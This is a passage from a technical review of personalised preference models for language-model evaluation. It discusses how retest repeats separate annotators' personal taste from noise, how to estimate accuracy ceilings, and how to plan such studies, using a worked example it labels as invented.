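The advantage is also modest. PersonaJudge did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts the annotator's own most frequent label. It was 1.9 points worse than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness. The rule does fairly well because some people choose "neutral" much more than others. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, those who often chose "neutral" in one tended to do so in the other (r = 0.73). He and colleagues generally balanced the examples between neutral and other judgments, so the model could not just count labels. It may have picked up something subtler,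 but so far this has not helped significantly more than knowing how often each person chooses "neutral".

He and colleagues also examined judgments where an annotator disagreed with the majority, so a perfect prediction of the consensus would always be wrong. PersonaJudge predicted the annotator's label 36–37% of the time. Random guessing among three labels would be right 33% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that PersonaJudge captures individual annotators' views.

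The paper's largest improvement, 9.9 points, compares the recommended version, which has eight explained examples, with the same language model given no examples, so it does not measure a gain from personalisation. The researchers also picked that version from 64 combinations of settings after seeing all the results, which tends to exaggerate the improvement. They acknowledge that a delayed retest would have given a ceiling for accuracy.

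The purchasing study found a much larger difference. Each participant read a shopper's profile and a product description, then chose the most that an AI agent should do on its own: not buy, ask first, or buy automatically. The researchers varied a few facts, such as whether the item was returnable and how well the description answered the shopper's main concern. They fitted a simple model to each person's labels. Its accuracy in predicting that person's other answers ranged from 55% to 93%, with a median of about 72%. The same kind of model fitted to everyone else's labels was 30–68% accurate.

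Shimizu and colleagues correctly argue that pure noise would weaken this effect, not create it, because random answers can't be predicted from a person's other answers. The study had no retest, but if 93% is close to the true accuracy for the most predictable person, that person would have to repeat at least 87% of their answers on one (derived here). However, with so few test answers per person, the highest of 15 scores is probably too high by chance.

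The argument does not show that the differences between people would last. Someone could decide at the start of the task never to allow automatic purchases of non-returnable items, apply that rule throughout, and choose a different rule a month later. Part of the gain may also come from learning how cautious each person is overall, rather than which facts matter to them.

Personal labels were probably so useful here, and so useless for RBD, because the purchasing cases differ in only a few listed facts, which recur from one product to the next. A person's rule may therefore be visible after a few dozen answers. The facts that separate two chatbot replies are much harder to list. The personal rules also carried over poorly between domains. For the one participant who judged every case, a model trained on fashion purchases and tested on hotel bookings, or the reverse, was right only 31–32%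 of the time, compared with 83–91% within the same domain. If tastes in chatbot replies also depend on the topic, a single set of weights per user will miss much of what is personal about those tastes.

*P-GenRM* has a language model write a description of the user's preferences for each new request, instead of using a fixed set of weights. On the filtered PRISM data, it scored two points above a shared model trained on the same population. Three older per-user methods scored 57–58%, five or more points below the shared model, so using personal information badly can be worse than ignoring it. But P-GenRM also generates written reasoning before scoring a response and has several extra training stages, both of which could improve a shared model too.

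Replacing a user's own history in P-GenRM with the histories of eight similar users lowered accuracy on PRISM from 65.3% to 57.7%. The drop suggests that personal taste matters, but some of it may come from losing information about the topic, because a user's own history can include earlier turns of the same conversation. Using only the user's other conversations would separate the two effects.

### Why simulated users have no human noise ceiling

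The comparison by Dong and colleagues found large gains from personalisation only for simulated users. In P-SOUPS, the users are combinations of opposing preferences about expertise, detail and style. In Personal-LLM, the eight users are simulated by existing reward models, and each user's preferred response is the one its model scores higher. The real people were the five TL;DR annotators who had supplied the most labels. On their choices, nearly all the methods, personalised or not, performed about equally well.

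Dong and colleagues say this is because the TL;DR annotators disagreed less. At least one annotator differed from the rest on 49% of the pairs, compared with 87% in Personal-LLM and 100% in P-SOUPS. All of the disagreement in the simulated datasets reflects lasting differences between users, but some of it in TL;DR must be noise, so the real annotators may differ in taste on fewer than 49% of the pairs.

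One of the study's measures of a dataset is intra-user consistency, which it lists as 1 for both simulated datasets and as a question mark for TL;DR, where no one had measured it. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency is probably no higher than 0.9, citing the range that survey researchers consider desirable for Cronbach's alpha. But Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent people's answers are across the questions in a survey, not how often they repeat an answer to the same question, so it is weak evidence about the ceiling for TL;DR.

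They also define the "room for personalization" as the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the rate at which users repeat their own choices on a retest. The idea is sound, but the retest rate is the wrong upper limit because a perfect model can beat it. If users repeat 75% of their choices and a shared model scores 73%, this definition leaves room for a gain of two points. A perfect model could score as high as 85%, a gain of twelve points.

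A simulated user with a fixed rule always makes the same choice when shown the same pair, so the retest rate and the accuracy ceiling are both 100%. This holds even when the two options score 5.01 and 5.00, where a person would choose almost at random. A better model could avoid any mistake made about such a user, and label noise does not shrink the difference in measured accuracy between two models.

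High scores are much less suspicious when the users are simulated. On the PersonalLLM dataset (which Dong and colleagues call Personal-LLM), Lee and colleagues report 95.3% for their per-user model and 90.4% for a shared model when the simulated users were most diverse. A score of 95.3% on human users would require a retest rate of at least 91%, but these simulated users are mathematical formulas, so the model only has to learn the formulas well.

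Human-like noise would shrink this gain but would not fully explain the difference between simulated and real users. If 20% of the simulated labels were reversed, scores of 90.4% and 95.3% would fall to about 74% and 77%, and the gain would fall from 4.9 points to 2.9 (derived here). The same models scored only 60.1% and 61.8% on PRISM, so real preferences must be noisier than a 20% reversal rate or harder to predict from the text, and probably both.

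A language model that simulates a user by drawing its answers at random may contradict itself, as *Rating Roulette* found with AI judges. Researchers can easily measure that inconsistency by repeating the questions, but the resulting ceiling on measured accuracy applies to the language model, not to the people it imitates.

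## How to plan repeats that can support a claim of per-user gain

In the studies that fitted per-user models to real people's choices, no one was asked to make the same choice twice, so there was no way to determine how much of the disagreement between users was taste and how much was noise. Adding repeats to such a study takes fairly little extra effort. The conclusions they can support depend on which pairs people see again, when they see them and what answers they can give.

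### What only a repeat can separate

Imagine a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair, and an entry showing whether that user picked response A. The entries vary partly because some responses are more popular than others (item variance) and partly because some users pick A more often than others (rater variance). Beyond that, a user may like a particular response more than those two facts would predict (rater-by-item variance), or may have given an answer they would not give next time (residual variance). These parts add up:

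total variance = item + rater + rater-by-item + residual

The rater-by-item part is the personal taste that a per-user model tries to learn. With only one answer per cell, it can't be separated from the residual because, as the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter explains, a personal preference looks just like a lucky guess. A second answer separates them, because taste affects both answers while noise, if it is independent, affects each one separately.

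The calculation is simple for pairwise choices if researchers decide at random which response to call A. Users then have no reason to favour A in general, so the rater variance is zero, and the two agreement rates give the other three parts (derived here):

| Source of variation | Share of variance | With r = 0.68 and a = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste (item) | 2a − 1 | 16% |
| Personal taste (rater-by-item) | 2(r − a) | 20% |
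| Noise (residual) | 2(1 − r) | 64% |

Here r is retest agreement and a is inter-rater agreement. Without repeats, an analyst would know only that 84% of the variation was personal taste or noise. The 20% still includes differences in how certain each user is, so a per-user model may gain nothing.

### Private and shared taste in faces

Psychologists have used repeated ratings to measure how much judgments of beauty depend on private taste. Hönekopp (2006) argued in *Once more* that experts on facial attractiveness had misread Cronbach's alpha as evidence that people largely share one standard. Alpha calculated across raters measures the reliability of the group's average rating, so it can be close to 1 in a large group even if any two members agree only moderately. In Hönekopp's three experiments, private and shared taste influenced ratings about equally.

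Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the same method to faces and abstract paintings. Ninety-five women rated 100 of each on a seven-point scale, then rated them all again a week later. The researchers told some of the women to follow their own taste and the rest to guess what other people would like. The own-taste group gave these results:

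| Source of variation | Faces | Abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 44.7% | 15.9% |
| Private taste | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| Rater's general level | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Differences between sessions | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Residual | 18.2% | 22.6% |

Private taste therefore made up 36% of taste in faces and 74% of taste in paintings. If the women had rated everything only once, the residual would have counted as private taste, and these figures would have been about 50% and 81% (derived here). Hönekopp's complaint about alpha also applies to the paintings, where alpha was 0.92 even though two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2 on average.

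The 36% and 74% figures exclude each rater's overall rating level, because a woman who gives high ratings may like more faces or may favour the top of the scale. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* excludes it for the same reason. Choices between randomly labelled responses avoid this ambiguity.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* compares retest correlations with correlations between raters. The retest correlation was 0.87 for gender and 0.62 for dominance, while the correlation between raters was 0.79 for gender and 0.37 for dominance. The wider gap for dominance suggests that private taste plays a much larger part in those judgments. The study treats the retest correlation as the upper bound on how well two raters can agree. A perfect model of one rater could correlate with that rater's judgments up to the square root of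 the retest correlation, which is about 0.79 for dominance.

The balance between private and shared taste also depends on the range of items and the response format. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* notes that Hönekopp's results depended considerably on how varied the faces were. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (2023) found more shared variance when the faces were more diverse, and when people answered yes or no instead of using a multi-point scale. A test set of closely matched responses will probably make preferences look more personal than one that includes many bad responses.

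Instructions also affect how much personal taste raters show. When Leder and colleagues asked women to guess other people's taste, the private share fell from 36% to 27% for faces and from 74% to 68% for paintings. Paid labellers who follow a company's definition of a good response may likewise show less personal taste than users who choose what they want to read.

### Choosing and presenting the repeats

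Researchers should draw the repeated pairs at random from the test set before anyone has answered. A retest rate measured on unusually hard pairs, like the texts in Abercrombie's experiment, would give the wrong ceiling on accuracy for an ordinary test.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how robots should behave in social situations, drew 20 of its 1,800 scenarios at random and showed every participant the same 20 twice. Using the same items makes it easy to compare participants, but the average retest rate depends heavily on those 20. If retest rates vary between items with a standard deviation of 12 points, roughly the real variation in Abercrombie's experiment, the average over 20 items has a standard error of 2.7 points however many people take part (derived here). Drawing a separate sample for each user largely removes this error.

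Raters should not see their earlier answers, and nothing should mark a pair as a repeat. They should also choose again rather than approve their old choice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 items, explained their labels, and two months later judged under blinded conditions whether these labels and explanations made sense. Approval is an easier test than choosing again, because someone who finds two answers reasonable can approve either. The annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on items classed as ambiguous, where one would expect more reversals if they had to choose again.

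The software should randomise the left–right order every time it shows a pair, and record the order used. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of preferences in text and audio, warns that researchers can't adjust binary ratings afterwards for recency, the tendency to favour whatever came last. With random order, about half the repeats will swap the two responses. If users agree with themselves much less on the swapped repeats than on the others, position is affecting their choices.

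Some repeats should come later in the same session and others days or weeks afterwards. Memory of earlier answers and changes of mind both widen the gap between the agreement rates for the two kinds of repeat, so a small gap suggests that neither has much effect, but a large gap could come from either or both.

### Forced choices between equally good responses

When a rater has to choose between two responses she considers equally good, she may reverse her choice on a retest without changing her opinion. If she considers the responses equally good in 40% of pairs and picks at random on those, but has firm preferences on the rest, her retest agreement will be 80%, and every reversal will come from the forced choice.

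In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish between the option a rater picks and all the options the rater considers reasonable. They prove that unless raters can give an answer that means "both", their choices can't reveal how many of them accept both options, even if they never make mistakes. In their simulations of choosing an AI judge, one rating per item with that answer available worked as well as three without it. Those ratings came from different people, so a retest of the same rater might not benefit as much.

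Forced choices can also make people look too consistent. If Ruth always settles a tie by taking the shorter response, she will never reverse a choice, and she will seem to care about length more than she does. Another user might always take the longer one. A per-user model could learn both habits and achieve a real gain in measured accuracy without giving either user responses they like better.

One solution is to let users say that two responses are equally good or equally bad, then ask which they would take if they had to choose. Most accuracy tests need that forced choice. With the tie answers, the analyst can count the reversals that involve a tie and report them separately from reversals between two clear preferences.

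### More repeats or more pairs

The best use of a fixed budget depends on what the researchers want to estimate. Aiyer and Shao studied how to rank AI models by their average value to users. They call each combination of a user and a task a context, and ask how many times a user must compare the same two models within one context. They prove that a number of repeats proportional to log(1/ε) is necessary and sufficient, where ε is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking has to detect.

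The obvious method does much worse. It estimates the difference in value in each context, keeps the estimate within the allowed range and averages the results. When the true difference is at the edge of the range, only errors in one direction get cut off, so the average is biased. The number of repeats needed to reduce this bias enough grows at least as fast as 1/ε².

A better method picks a random number of repeats for each context, usually a small one, and gives later repeats more weight because they are rarer. It needs only a constant number of repeats per context on average, between 1 and 2.24 in one set of simulations. The number of contexts needed still grows roughly as 1/ε², so most of the budget should go on new contexts. The proof concerns average rankings, not accuracy ceilings, and assumes that choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with a known scale.

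Ceilings are harder to estimate precisely. Even with unlimited pairs, two answers per pair can leave a 12.5-point range for the ceiling. Four answers reduce the widest possible range to about 6.8 points and eight to about 3.5 (derived here), so each doubling only about halves it.

A study also needs many pairs to benefit from those extra answers. If retest agreement is 68%, between 15% and 24% of pairs must split two–two over four answers, and the exact share helps to locate the ceiling. With 300 pairs, the 95% interval for this share is about ±4.5 points, which is as wide as the whole range. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 6,000 pairs.

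With 900 extra judgments, a study can repeat 900 pairs once or 300 pairs three times. The standard error of the retest rate is about 1.6 points in both cases (also derived here). Repeating more pairs once is usually better, because it covers more of the test set and gives users less opportunity to remember their answers.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) offers some indirect support. It predicted the votes of panels of raters, and in all three datasets the first extra vote on an item improved the predictions more than twice as much as the second. Spreading a fixed number of votes across many items beat concentrating them on a few at all 15 budget settings tested. But these votes came from different people, and a second answer from the same person provides different information.

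### Using repeats to check individual raters

Companies can also use repeats for quality control, which Liu and colleagues call self-consistency monitoring. The usual alternative is to have an expert check the annotator's work, but the expert may have different preferences. In three of the four datasets Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 labels to judge an annotator with reasonable reliability.

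They prove a limit on how well any method can estimate η, the share of pairs an annotator judges carefully, from n repeats. The average error in the worst case can't shrink faster than

1 / ((1 − δ) × √n)

where δ measures how often a careful annotator still wavers. Halving the error therefore takes at least about four times as many repeats. The corresponding limit for expert checks is larger when careful annotators rarely waver.

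This result does not show that an inconsistent annotator is careless, because the agreement rate determines only the product η(1 − δ). An annotator who repeats 68% of their choices might be careful 36% of the time and never waver, or might always be careful but often waver. If a careful annotator's two answers are independent, δ equals 4p(1 − p), which reaches 1 for an even choice (derived here). Repeating such a pair provides no information about carefulness. Estimating a noise ceiling doesn't require separating carelessness from wavering, because both make labels harder to predict.

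*RobotEQ 3.0* gives participants with more stable answers more influence on its overall results. This is risky with only a few repeats per person. If 100 users all had a true retest rate of 68% and repeated ten choices each, about 12 would give the same answer on at least nine and about 19 would do so on no more than five. The first group would get more weight only by chance. If some people really are more consistent, the weighting would also favour their tastes over everyone else's.

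### A plan for 100 users

Suppose researchers want to test a per-user model on 100 people. The results below are invented, and the calculations are derived here.

The researchers first collect each user's training comparisons. Two weeks later, each user judges 40 test pairs drawn at random from a pool of 400, so about ten people judge each pair. Ten of each user's 40 pairs appear again later in the session, and the same ten appear once more after another two weeks. These repeats add 20 judgments per user, which brings the total across all users to 6,000, not counting the training comparisons. The researchers score both models only on each user's first answer to each pair, so repeated pairs don't count more than others.

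| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Retest agreement, same session | 74% | 71–77% |
| Retest agreement, two weeks later | 68% | 65–71% |
| Agreement between users | 58% | 56–60% |
| Per-user ceiling, from the two-week rate | 68–80% | 65–83% |
| Shared ceiling | 58–70% | 56–72% |
| Shared model's accuracy | 62% | |
| Per-user model's accuracy | 65% | |
| Personalisation gain | 3.0 points | 1.2–4.8 points |

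Each ceiling's interval combines the range that the agreement rate allows with the sampling error in that rate. The two-week rate fits this model better because the model's training labels were two weeks old when the test began. The same-session rate would put the ceiling at 74–85%, so fresher training labels might allow higher accuracy, unless users were more consistent in the same session only because they remembered their answers.

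The retest intervals assume that users' true rates have a standard deviation of ten points, and the interval for the gain assumes that their true gains have a standard deviation of six points. Treating all 4,000 test judgments as independent would make the interval for the gain too narrow, at ±1.4 points instead of ±1.8. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items produced higher p-values and required larger budgets. In a real study, researchers could estimate these intervals by repeatedly resampling users, keeping each user's answers together.

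The repeats reduce precision only slightly. If the researchers had used the same 2,000 judgments on new test pairs, the interval for the gain would have narrowed only from ±1.8 points to ±1.6, and they would have had no estimate of the ceiling. Recruiting more users helps more, since 200 users with 40 test pairs each would narrow the interval to ±1.3. With 100 users, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points in measured accuracy, so it could easily miss a gain of one point.

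A fair summary would be, "The per-user model was 3.0 points more accurate than the shared model (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). When asked again after two weeks, users made the same choice 68% of the time, so the ceiling on per-user accuracy is between 68% and 80%, or between 65% and 83% with sampling error." The researchers should also say how they handled ties and confirm that the two models differed only in their personal part. They should not report that the model reached 96% (65/68) of the possible accuracy, because 68% is only the lowest ceiling the observed repeat rate allows.

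The repeats are most informative on pairs where the two models make different predictions, because any gain must come from those pairs. Suppose the models disagree on 800 of the 4,000 test judgments, and the per-user model is right on 460 of them and the shared model on 340, a difference of 120 judgments, or three points over the whole test. About 200 of the two-week repeats should involve such pairs. If users repeat 60% of those choices, the best possible accuracy on these pairs is between 60% and 72%. The shared model was right on only 42.5% of them, so the best possible predictions would gain between 3.5 and 6.0 points over the whole test. The per-user model's three-point gain is therefore between 50% and 86% of the possible gain, before allowing for an uncertainty of about seven points in the 60% repeat rate.

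The same check helps to explain a result of no gain, where each model is right on half of the disputed pairs. If users repeated 90% of their choices on those pairs, perfect predictions would have gained at least eight points, so the model must have learned the wrong things about them. If they repeated only 52%, perfect predictions would have gained at most two points and possibly only 0.4, so even a very good per-user model might have shown no measurable gain.
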